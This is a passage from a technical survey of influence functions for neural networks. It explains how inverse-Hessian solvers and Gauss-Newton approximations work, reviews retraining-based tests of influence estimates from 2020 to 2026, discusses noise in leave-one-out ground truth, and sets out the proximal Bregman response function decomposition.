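At each step, LiSSA replaces H with the Hessian of one randomly drawn example, which equals H on average. Koh and Liang used LiSSA in their logistic regression check and suggested drawing a small batch at each step for non-convex models. Versions for neural networks, such as the one in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), replace H in the recursion with α(H + λI), where α is a step size that keeps the eigenvalues in the range where the recursion converges.

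Both methods need positive eigenvalues. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.5, the series gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct value of 2. With eigenvalue −0.5, it gives 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and keeps growing, although the correct value is −2. A smaller step size slows the growth but can't stop it. Conjugate gradients works by minimising a function, and a negative eigenvalue makes that function fall forever in one direction, so it has no minimum. These solvers require the repair, but the inversion itself does not, because −0.5 has an inverse.

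Eigenvalues that are too large also make the series diverge. With a = 3, its partial sums are 1, −1, 3, −5. Koh and Liang avoided this by scaling the loss down, tuning the scale by trial when they had no upper limit on the curvature. *HyperINF* (2024) observes that researchers often just assume LiSSA has converged after a reasonable number of steps.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

Koh and Liang trained a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image, to recognise MNIST digits. Because they would have to retrain it many times, they gave it only 2,616 parameters, in seven sets of convolutional layers, and used 10% of the training images. They trained it for 500,000 iterations on batches of 500 images. It still hadn't converged, because another 500,000 iterations, each using all the training images, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had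 negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01.

They then picked a test image that the network misclassified and used conjugate gradients to compute the influence estimates. For each of the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, they removed the image, continued training from θ̃ for 30,000 steps, and measured the change in test loss. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

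The agreement is lower than in the logistic regression check, but the estimates were still informative about how this network changed when an image was removed from training, even though the derivation didn't apply to it. How far this result generalizes depends on the design of the test.

The network was small relative to its data. It was trained on a tenth of MNIST, about 5,500 images, or two per parameter. The logistic regression had three times as many parameters as the network. Larger networks often have more parameters than training examples, and influence estimates tend to be less accurate in that setting even for convex models.

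Choosing the 100 images with the largest estimates leaves out any image with a small estimate whose removal would have had a large effect. It can also make a correlation look more informative than it is. Suppose that half the estimates scatter around 1 and half around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.4 within each group, and that the actual effects do the same. If each image's estimate and effect fall in the same group but are otherwise unrelated, the Pearson correlation is still 0.86. A correlation of 0.86 alone therefore doesn't establish that the estimates ranked the helpful images correctly among themselves.

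Finally, the retraining started from the trained weights and ran for only 30,000 steps, 6% of the original run, so the network had limited opportunity to move to a different region of the loss. That suits a local estimate, and it reduced the computation for 100 runs from 50 million steps to 3 million. But it doesn't show what would have happened if the image had been missing from the start.

### Losses with corners

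The digit network used tanh, a smooth function, between its layers. Many networks instead use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so it has a corner at zero where the second derivative doesn't exist. Koh and Liang's evidence on corners comes from the support vector machine described earlier, where smoothing the corner in the loss raised the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and retraining results to 0.95.

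The loss in that model is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the label times the model's output. They replaced it with

t · log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t))

which approaches the original as t shrinks. The curvature of the rounded loss is 1/(4t) at the corner, or 250 for the t = 0.001 they used, and it falls towards zero on both sides. An example close to the corner therefore contributes a lot of curvature, and one far away contributes almost none. Koh and Liang concluded that one could train a model with corners and swap in smoothed parts only for the influence calculation.

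This is indirect evidence for ReLU networks, because the support vector machine had only one corner per example, at the output, while a ReLU network has corners at every hidden unit, and they shift as the weights change. But ignoring the corners may cause less error in a network trained with the usual classification loss, because that loss adds curvature of its own.

### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

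In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) point out that the negative eigenvalues of a real network's Hessian aren't necessarily small, so the damped Hessian H + λI can still have some. Raising λ enough to remove them also flattens the differences in curvature that the inverse Hessian is meant to capture.

Later work has therefore mostly replaced H itself. The Hessian of a network's training loss splits into two parts:

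H = G + R, with G = (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ

Jᵢ holds the first derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Aᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The remainder R contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs, each multiplied by the first derivative of the loss with respect to that output.

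If the loss is convex in the outputs, as the standard classification loss is, all the negative curvature comes from R. In logistic regression, the outputs are linear in the parameters, so R is zero and G is the exact Hessian. Using G for a network amounts to treating its outputs as linear near θ̃.

A network with two parameters shows the difference. Let its output be a · b, the target 1, and the loss half the squared error. The eigenvalues are:

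| Parameters | Output | Hessian | Gauss-Newton Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0 |
| a = b = 1 | 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

At the first point, the output is far from the target, and R changes both eigenvalues. At the second point, the fit is perfect, so R vanishes. One eigenvalue is still zero, because raising a and lowering b to compensate keeps the output at 1. The Gauss-Newton Hessian therefore still needs damping to be invertible, but any positive amount is enough, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) lists five papers from 2021 to 2024 that use a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian.

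*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) names two situations in which R is negligible: when the network fits nearly every training example, and when it is so wide that its outputs stay close to linear in the parameters during training. In ReLU networks, the entries of R are zero for two weights in the same layer but can be nonzero for weights in different layers.

### What the inverse Hessian contributes

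Some methods for language models skip the inverse Hessian and multiply the two gradients directly. This omits a rescaling that Klochkov and Liu describe. Apart from an overall scale, the damped inverse multiplies a gradient's component along each eigenvector by λ/(λⱼ + λ), where λⱼ is the eigenvalue and λ is the damping. For OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, they estimated the largest eigenvalue at about 780 and used damping of 5. With these values, the inverse shrinks the component along the top eigenvector to 0.6% of its size and leaves components with eigenvalues far below 5 almost unchanged.

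They suggest that the steep directions reflect general features of language and the flat ones more specific content. To illustrate this, they compared the gradients of ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, with and without the inverse. Unrelated sentences looked more alike without the inverse, so the paraphrases stood out more clearly with it. Twenty sentences are too few to confirm the interpretation, but the reweighting follows from the algebra.

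Wang and colleagues tested the flat directions more directly, on networks trained on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images. They evaluated estimates with the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data, predict each outcome by adding up the estimates for the examples in the subset, and take the Spearman correlation between predictions and outcomes. When Wang and colleagues kept only the steep directions, the score dropped substantially.

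This finding matters for LiSSA because LiSSA converges most slowly in those flat directions. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps of size α acts like extra damping of about 1/(αJ). After 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the extra damping is about 0.1, ten times the amount Koh and Liang deliberately chose.

On GPT-2, a small language model, Li and colleagues came close to the score of the full calculation while modelling the curvature in only a limited number of the steepest directions. Their method kept the other directions and treated their curvature as zero before damping, so this result is compatible with the previous one. An estimate needs both accurate curvature where the loss is steep and the gradient where it is flat.

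### Making the solvers converge

*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that LiSSA's steps are identical to those of stochastic gradient descent on the function that conjugate gradients minimises. Klochkov and Liu used this connection to replace trial and error with rules for choosing the step size and batch size. The largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton Hessian sets the step size, and the Hessian's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by that largest eigenvalue sets a minimum batch size. Below that size, the method may not converge even with a suitable step size.

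With damping of 5, their rules gave about 150 steps for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, and 2,000 for the language model Mistral 7B. The number of steps grows as damping shrinks, and with damping of 0.01 the same rules would give more than 50,000 for ResNet-18.

They compared the results with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the parameters obtained by raising the loss on one example while staying close to the trained model's predictions and weights. For 25 training images and 500 test images, the two often agreed or were both close to zero. For some training images, both were large but disagreed, possibly because the parameters had moved too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. A converged solver therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, even of this more local target.

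### Does more exact curvature help?

An exact inverse of the wrong matrix need not predict retraining any better than a rough one, so Hong and colleagues tested whether accuracy pays. They trained small tanh networks on 1,797 images of digits, 8 pixels on a side, and computed estimates with five versions of the curvature. They started with the full Hessian and simplified it in steps:

1. The Gauss-Newton Hessian drops R.
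2. The block version also ignores interactions between layers.
3. EK-FAC approximates each layer's block by combining two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the eigenvalues.
4. K-FAC leaves out that correction.

Each setting required about 5,000 retrained networks. Curvature approximations closer to the full Hessian generally gave higher linear datamodeling scores, but the differences narrowed as training went on. For an eight-layer network, the table gives each simplification's share of the total curvature error and of the total drop in score.

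| Simplification | Error, 10 epochs | Drop in score, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Drop in score, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to blocks | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), dropping R barely changed the measured curvature error but caused most of the drop in score. The standard repair can therefore remove useful information from a network that is far from converged, such as one whose training stopped early. Hong and colleagues could include the full Hessian because they inverted it directly, without damping, and set to zero only the inverses of eigenvalues with absolute value below 0.0001. They didn't test other cut-offs, and this one removes some of the flat directions that Wang and colleagues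 found important.

On larger networks, Wang and colleagues compared EK-FAC with their own method, ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it with a few hundred steps of the series. ASTRA scored higher in almost every setting, often around 0.5 for a single model. For a convolutional network trained on colour photographs, ASTRA estimates averaged over several training runs scored 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC. Averaging helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues suggest that inaccurate products limit the score in some settings and that the formula's assumptions, such as a unique minimum, limit it in others.

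They also mention published comparisons in which LiSSA did worse than multiplying the gradients directly. Since LiSSA approaches the exact inverse-Hessian-vector product if it converges, those results may be due more to the solver settings than to influence estimates themselves.

The evidence from language models is less uniform. Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the highest-ranked training sentences contained the grammatical pattern or fact that a test sentence depended on. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and ignoring curvature did worst overall. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues brought no clear improvement, although it had mattered in the small networks trained on digits. Finding relevant sentences is a different task from predicting the outcome of retraining, so the two results don't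 conflict directly.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, measured the effects of retraining with 400 fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. A method that differentiates through the whole training run, and so needs no inverse Hessian, scored 0.98. Better curvature estimates might raise the first two scores, but Wang and colleagues obtained around 0.5 with much more accurate inverse-Hessian-vector products, which suggests that better estimates would close only part of the gap.

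## Retraining tests on small networks, 2020 to 2023

Koh and Liang had compared influence estimates with retraining on a single small network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) made the same comparison on networks with a few dozen to about 25 million parameters. The estimates agreed well with retraining for some networks and almost not at all for others. By 2023, other researchers had found that the retraining results were often unreliable too.

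### Iris networks with an exact Hessian

Basu and colleagues started with Iris, a dataset with four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The networks were small enough that they could compute and invert the exact Hessian, so no error could come from an approximate solver. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, using all the training flowers in every step, and picked the test flower with the highest loss. Then they removed the most influential sixth of the training flowers one at a time. After each removal, they continued training from the existing parameters for 7,500 steps and compared the change in test loss with the influence estimate.

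For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay (an L2 penalty on the weights) and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so inverting it required damping of 0.001, and the formula was much worse at predicting how far the parameters would move.

Nearly flat directions may explain part of this. In such a direction the new minimum can be far away, and gradient descent approaches it slowly. With a curvature of 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, retraining covers about 7% of the distance in 7,500 steps, while the formula with damping of 0.001 predicts half. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, so retraining gets closer to the minimum that the formula assumes.

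Larger networks gave worse estimates. When Basu and colleagues widened the network from 8 units to 50, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also fell with depth, and had dropped considerably by eight layers. Beyond five layers, the formula did poorly even at ranking the flowers by how far removing each one moved the parameters. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, and Basu and colleagues attribute the errors partly to this increase in curvature.

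High curvature alone doesn't make a linear estimate inaccurate, though. If the loss is quadratic, a Newton step is exact however large the curvature is. The error depends on how much the curvature changes between the old and new parameters, which the largest eigenvalue at one point doesn't measure. Basu and colleagues also tested a deeper network with weight decay increased from 0.03 to 0.075. The largest eigenvalue fell and the Spearman correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.72. That fits their explanation, but the extra weight decay also added curvature in the flat directions.

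On Iris, estimates from LiSSA had only slightly lower correlations than estimates from the exact inverse. The difference was larger for deeper networks.

### Choosing the training examples and the test point

Basu and colleagues then trained a network like Koh and Liang's, with about 2,600 parameters, on a tenth of MNIST. For each of several test images with high losses, they removed the 100 training images with the highest influence estimates and another 100 around the 30th percentile, one at a time.

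With weight decay, the correlations were consistently significant for the top 100 images, in line with Koh and Liang's result, but much lower for images around the 30th percentile. Without weight decay, they were poor for both groups. The correlations also began to fall once weight decay exceeded 0.01.

Basu and colleagues conclude that only the estimates for the most influential images are precise. But a correlation also depends on how widely the true effects are spread. Suppose every estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between effects and estimates is about 0.89. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, it is about 0.20, with errors of the same size. The estimates around the 30th percentile varied less than those at the top, so some drop in correlation was to be expected.

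Testing only the top-ranked images tends to produce a high correlation, which is hard to compare with results from studies that score every training example.

The correlation also depended on the test image. With weight decay and only the top training images, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across the high-loss test images. Koh and Liang tested the digit network on a single test image, so their correlation of 0.86 could have been quite different with another one.

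### Deeper image classifiers

Basu and colleagues tested larger networks on the full MNIST dataset and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tested two images per network, those with the highest and the median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. Retraining started from the trained parameters and ran for 6% of the original number of steps. LeNet, the smallest standard network in the test, has about 44,000 parameters, and VGG13 and the two ResNets are much deeper. The table lists some of the Spearman correlations.

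| Dataset and network | Highest-loss image, weight decay | Median-loss image, weight decay | Highest-loss image, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| MNIST, VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
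| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the correlations mostly fell as the networks got deeper, and weight decay raised them. The CIFAR-10 results were less consistent. VGG13, the slightly deeper VGG14, and ResNet-18 all had higher correlations without weight decay. The deep networks also mostly had higher correlations on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, although CIFAR-10's photographs are harder to classify.

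Basu and colleagues suggest that networks of similar depth are less over-parameterised on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. This could be true in the sense that CIFAR-10, the harder task, uses more of a network's capacity, but not in the sense of parameters per image, because the two datasets have similar numbers of training images. They used a weight decay of 0.001 for all architectures and suggest that each may need its own value.

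Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each correlation comes from one test image and 40 removals. If the 40 removed images were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.13 to 0.65 for a correlation of 0.42, and 0.48 to 0.83 for a correlation of 0.69. The two intervals for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 overlap, so the apparent harm from weight decay there is uncertain. The gap between the small network and ResNet-50 on MNIST is too large to attribute to chance in the sample.

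The correlations were poor throughout for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. Basu and colleagues also ran tests on eight test images with different levels of loss. The Pearson and Spearman correlations were 0.91 and 0.78 for the small MNIST network, but only 0.15 and 0.11 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

### The ImageNet test

The largest test used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. Basu and colleagues picked two test photographs at random, a kit fox and a Gila monster. For each, they removed the 50 most influential training photographs one at a time, retraining for two epochs after each removal, about 5% of the original training time. For both test photographs, the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15.

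They doubted the retraining results as much as the estimates. To check the retraining results, they continued training on all the data for two epochs. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test photograph and rose by 0.066 on the other. The fall must have been on the kit fox, whose loss started at 2.634, because the Gila monster's loss started at only 0.081. Removing one photograph in 1.2 million would normally be expected to change the loss far less.

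Training usually presents the data in random order, so retraining can shift the results by a different amount in each run, and those differences can hide the effect of the missing photograph. An identical shift in every run would not have affected the correlation. Basu and colleagues found that the retraining results varied a lot, so the low correlations on ImageNet don't show whether the estimates were wrong.

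They suggested removing groups of examples instead, which should have a larger effect relative to the noise. In their first results with groups, the correlations for ResNet-18 were low, ranging from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, depending on group size.

### Is warm-start retraining a valid ground truth?

All of these tests used warm-start retraining, which continues from the trained parameters. Basu and colleagues defend this as a practical substitute for cold-start retraining, which takes too much computation even for medium-sized networks. They compared the two methods and found that the resulting parameters were close and that influence estimates correlated similarly with the results of both.

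The second finding is the stronger evidence. Removing one example barely changes the parameters, so two sets of parameters can look close and still differ by more than that change. Neither finding shows that the two methods would agree for much larger networks.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that this retraining procedure is invalid for most applications of deep learning. They tracked the test loss while retraining an Iris network and a small MNIST network with 128 hidden units. The loss settled smoothly for the Iris network but jumped sharply for the MNIST network, which they interpret as the MNIST network leaving its original minimum. If so, retraining no longer measures a local change, and the formula can predict only local changes. But too large a step size near the minimum could also cause such jumps, and the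 experiment didn't distinguish between the two explanations.

They also repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation. They attribute the difference from Basu and colleagues' results to the lack of repetition and statistical testing in the earlier work.

However, the two experiments also differ in that Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed the influence estimates for that layer alone. When the earlier layers of an ordinary classifier are fixed, its last layer is a logistic regression on their features, so its loss is convex. Adding layers changes the features, but the loss stays convex. The result therefore doesn't rule out the decline that Basu and colleagues found when they used the Hessian of the whole network. Bae and colleagues, who varied width and depth in 2022, also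 reached conclusions that conflict with those of Basu and colleagues.

On larger datasets, Epifano and colleagues found much the same pattern as Basu and colleagues. They tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13, with weight decay and ten repetitions each. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and the results got sharply worse as the number of parameters grew.

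They also question Spearman correlation as a measure of the estimates' accuracy. An Iris network and an MNIST network both scored about 0.85, but the estimates closely followed the actual changes only for Iris, and even there the scale differed. Rank correlations have this limitation for convex models too.

The researchers consider the validation methods flawed, but could not determine exactly where or why the methods fail. They add that flawed tests are not evidence that the influence estimates are uninformative.

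If training hasn't converged, the result of warm-start retraining also includes the effect of the extra training steps. Bae and colleagues consider this effect a nuisance, and suggest that influence estimates are arguably more useful than retraining to the extent that they exclude it.

### Differences between retraining runs

Cold-start retraining avoids the effect of extra training but adds randomness, because a network's final parameters depend on its random initial weights and the order of the training data. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) measured how much this randomness changes each example's apparent influence.

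Researchers trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with 1,000 training images and 200 test images from MNIST. They then retrained without each training image in turn, starting from the same initial weights, to measure its leave-one-out effect on each test image. They repeated the procedure with different initial weights and compared the two sets of effects.

The effects hardly agreed. Their average Pearson correlation was 0.043 and the Spearman correlation was 0.037. Of the 10% of training images with the largest effects in one set, 19% were also in the top 10% of the other, compared with 10% expected by chance. Changing only the order of the data gave a Pearson correlation of 0.112. On CoMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters, the correlations were close to zero in both cases.

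On MNIST, the effects in single pairs of networks that differed in both initial weights and data order had a Pearson correlation of 0.238 and a Spearman correlation of 0.050. When K and Søgaard averaged the effects over 20 networks and compared them with the averages from another 20, the correlations rose to 0.595 and 0.130. On CoMNIST, averaging over 20 networks brought no improvement.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, asked for which pairs of images the effect can be distinguished from noise. They used 150 training images of three MNIST digits and, separately, 500 images from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained a network from ten initialisations, with and without each training image, and saved it after each of the last five epochs. This gave 50 versions trained with each image and 50 trained without it.

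For each pair, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true average were zero. Researchers usually call an effect significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The table gives the average p-values for leave-one-out retraining.

| Training data and network | What varied between runs | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images, two-layer convolutional network | initial weights | 0.331 |
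| 150 MNIST images, two-layer convolutional network | order of the data only | 0.025 |
| 150 MNIST images, vision transformer | order of the data only | 0.786 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images, two-layer convolutional network | initial weights | 0.692 |
| All 60,000 MNIST images, two-layer convolutional network | initial weights | 0.761 |

For the small network trained on 150 MNIST images, the initial weights caused most of the noise. When every run started from the same initial weights, most effects were statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a larger pretrained model, and adjusted only about 600,000 of its parameters. Its p-values were high even when the initial weights were fixed. The figure for the full MNIST dataset comes from a sample of 1,000 pairs.

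These averages are better for comparing settings than for judging how many effects are real. If no training image had any effect, the p-values of a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5. The averages of 0.692 and 0.786 are higher, which suggests the test tends to overstate the noise.

Every experiment with a convolutional network found some pairs with consistent effects, but they were usually a minority. The vision transformer had practically none. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing and using influence estimates only on such pairs. However, finding them takes many training runs, which influence estimates are supposed to avoid.

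Later work has found similar noise. *f-INE* (2025) reports that test losses on individual examples differ widely between training runs, and that influence scores change when only the shuffling of the data changes. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) lists retraining noise as one reason leave-one-out results are a poor ground truth for neural networks. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) aim to predict the whole distribution of outcomes.

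### How noise limits the correlation

When the ground truth is noisy, even a perfect estimate can't correlate perfectly with it. Suppose that each measured effect is the true average effect plus independent random noise. The share of the variance that comes from the true effects is called the reliability:

R = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of noise)

Two independent sets of measurements then have a Pearson correlation of R on average, and a perfect estimate of the true effects has a correlation of √R with either set.

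For example, if the true effects on the test loss have a standard deviation of 0.001 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002, the variance of the noise is four times that of the effects, so R is 1/5. Averaging over several retraining runs divides the variance of the noise by the number of runs.

| Retraining runs averaged | Correlation between two sets of measurements | Highest correlation for a perfect estimate |
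|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

With a single run, an estimate that has a correlation of 0.8 with the true effects would score only about 0.36. Someone who saw that score could easily conclude that the method had failed.

K and Søgaard's figure of 0.043 for different initial weights on MNIST implies a limit of about 0.21 for single runs, and their figure of 0.595 for averages over 20 networks implies a limit of about 0.77. These limits apply to estimates of the average effect across many networks. An influence estimate comes from one network, however, and some of the apparent noise may be a real difference in how that network responds to a missing example, which the estimate could in principle also predict.

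Influence estimates can correlate highly with the results of warm-start retraining on small networks because every run starts from the same parameters that the estimate uses and continues only briefly. This avoids most of the randomness from initialisation.

The estimates are unstable too, so noise in the ground truth doesn't explain all of the disagreement. K and Søgaard computed them with an exact inverse Hessian and found a Pearson correlation of only 0.023 between estimates from networks with different initial weights. Averaging over 20 networks didn't help, as the correlation between two sets of averages was 0.005. Small changes in damping also changed the scores a lot. The estimates were not completely random, since the top tenths of the two averaged rankings overlapped by 29%.

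Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that the average influence estimates did not correlate with the average effects of retraining. The correlation was higher for pairs with significant effects, but still weak. The estimates agreed much better with the effect of one extra training step on the example, which is a small, local change to the network.

K and Søgaard proposed a test that needs no leave-one-out retraining. They added a small pattern to 100 training images of a 0 and labelled them as 1, so that the network would learn to classify any 0 with the pattern as a 1. A good method should rank these altered images as the most influential for test images with the same pattern. Influence estimates averaged over 20 networks did so on MNIST but not on the handwritten letters. The test checks whether a method can find the examples responsible for a prediction, not whether it predicts the size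 of their effect.

### Why non-convexity is not isolated as the cause

These experiments show that agreement between influence estimates and retraining depends on regularisation, architecture and the choice of test point. A high correlation for one network is therefore weak evidence about another. The experiments don't show how much of the disagreement is due to non-convexity, because the factors varied in them also affect convex models.

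An L2 penalty improves influence estimates in logistic regression too, so the benefit of weight decay in networks doesn't point to non-convexity in particular.

The decline in the accuracy of influence estimates with width on Iris could partly come from an error that also occurs in convex models. In a network with one hidden layer, going from 8 to 50 units raises the number of parameters from 67 to 403, while the dataset has only 150 flowers. In simulations by Zou and colleagues, influence estimates for weakly penalised logistic regressions with more parameters than examples missed most of the actual effect, even though the loss was convex. Deeper networks also have more parameters, and larger networks may be farther from convergence or vary more between runs.

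The best result on Iris also shows that influence estimates can be accurate even when the loss is non-convex. Reordering the five hidden units of that network gives up to 120 different sets of parameters with the same loss, whereas a strongly convex loss has a single minimum. Yet with weight decay, the estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the results of warm-start retraining.

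## Five sources of the gap, 2022

Networks violate several conditions behind influence estimates, and any of these violations can lower the estimates' correlation with retraining. The 2020 tests couldn't separate their effects. In 2022, Bae and colleagues did so by starting from cold-start retraining and changing one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence estimate. They measured how far the network's outputs moved with each change.

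### From retraining to the estimate

Let θ₀ be the initial parameters and θ̃ the parameters after training on all the data, whether or not training converged. As before, J(θ) is the training loss, ε = 1/n is the weight of the removed example z, and λ is the damping. D(θ), defined below, measures how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved from those of θ̃.

| Result | Objective | Starting point | Difference from the row above |
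|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | J(θ) − εL(z, θ) | θ₀ | |
| Warm-start retraining | J(θ) − εL(z, θ) | θ̃ | warm-start gap |
| Proximal retraining | J(θ) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̃‖² | θ̃ | proximity gap |
| PBRF | D(θ) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̃‖² | θ̃ | non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | the same, with quadratic and linear approximations | θ̃ | linearisation error |
| Influence estimate | the same, solved approximately by LiSSA | θ̃ | solver error |

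Bae and colleagues call the first three differences "gaps" because each is between the correct solutions to two different problems. The last two are errors because they come from solving one problem inexactly.

The total distance between cold-start retraining and the influence estimate is at most the sum of the five numbers. It can be smaller because changes in opposite directions can cancel in the total but still count in full in the sum, so the five numbers are not shares of the total.

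For each model, Bae and colleagues trained a base network for K epochs and drew 20 training examples at random. They ran cold-start retraining for 1.5K epochs, leaving out one of these examples at a time, and continued the other optimisations from θ̃ for K/2 epochs, so the total training length was the same. The cold-start runs reused the base network's initial parameters and, for the first K epochs, its order of batches. This removed much of the randomness that K and Søgaard had found between retraining runs.

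### The warm-start gap

The first change moves the starting point from θ₀ to θ̃. The warm-start gap arises because a deep network's loss is not guaranteed to have a single minimum. In regularised logistic regression the gap is zero, except for any difference that remains because the optimiser stops before reaching the minimum.

In a network with more parameters than examples, the two runs can fit the remaining data equally well and still make different predictions on other inputs. Warm-start retraining also begins with parameters that the removed example helped shape, and the objective does not require the network to undo that influence.

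### Damping changes what is estimated

Damping is used to make a deep network's Hessian invertible, which is not otherwise guaranteed, but Bae and colleagues show that damping also changes the quantity the influence formula approximates.

The penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̃‖² has zero slope at θ̃ and curvature λ in every direction. Adding it to the loss does not move a minimum at θ̃, but it changes the Hessian there from H to H + λI. The derivation for the convex case then applies unchanged and gives the damped formula. A damped estimate is therefore the linear approximation to retraining with a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.

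The effect of damping depends on the curvature in each direction. With λ = 0.001, damping shortens the predicted movement by 0.1% where the curvature is 1, by half where it is 0.001, and by about 99% where it is 0.00001. In logistic regression with an L2 penalty of 0.01, the curvature is at least 0.01 everywhere, so the same damping removes at most about 9% of a movement that is already tiny. A network can have many far flatter directions.

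The penalised problem resembles retraining that stops early, before gradient descent has moved far in the flat directions. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* gives the matching damping as roughly one divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps. Damping of 0.001 would correspond to 10,000 steps of size 0.1.

An unnoticed difference in damping had already affected a published comparison. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA gave more accurate results than conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues traced the difference in accuracy to the software, which used different damping for the two solvers. The solvers were approximating different quantities, so the comparison didn't show which was better.

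### Training that stopped early

The third change addresses the problem that the average gradient may not be zero at the trained parameters, θ̃. To exclude the effect of further training, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss with an objective for which θ̃ is already optimal. This objective is based mainly on the Bregman divergence.

Let ỹ be the trained model's output on an example with target t, and let y be some other output. The Bregman divergence of the loss is

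D(y, ỹ) = L(y, t) − L(ỹ, t) − ∇L(ỹ, t)ᵀ(y − ỹ)

where the gradient is with respect to the output. It is the height of the loss at y above the tangent drawn at ỹ. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero at y = ỹ.

For half the squared error, the formula becomes

½(y − t)² − ½(ỹ − t)² − (ỹ − t)(y − ỹ) = ½(y − ỹ)²

and the target drops out. Suppose the target is 5 and the trained model outputs 3. Moving the output to 4 improves the fit and moving it to 2 worsens it, but the divergence is 0.5 in both cases. It penalises any change to the prediction, including a correction. The label drops out of the usual classification loss too. For both losses, Bae and colleagues point out, minimising the divergence is equivalent to training on the model's own predictions in place of the labels.

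Averaging the divergence over all n training examples gives D(θ), the first term of the objective:

D(θ) − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̃‖²

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to those of the trained model. The second decreases as the loss on z increases, which imitates removing z. The third is the proximity penalty from the previous step. The parameters that minimise the sum are the PBRF for z.

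When the middle term has weight zero, only the other two terms remain, and both are nonnegative everywhere and zero at θ̃. The proximity penalty is positive everywhere else, so θ̃ is the only minimum. This holds even if training stopped partway and the Hessian of the original loss has negative eigenvalues. The argument requires only that the loss be convex in the model's outputs, so it also applies to non-convex networks.

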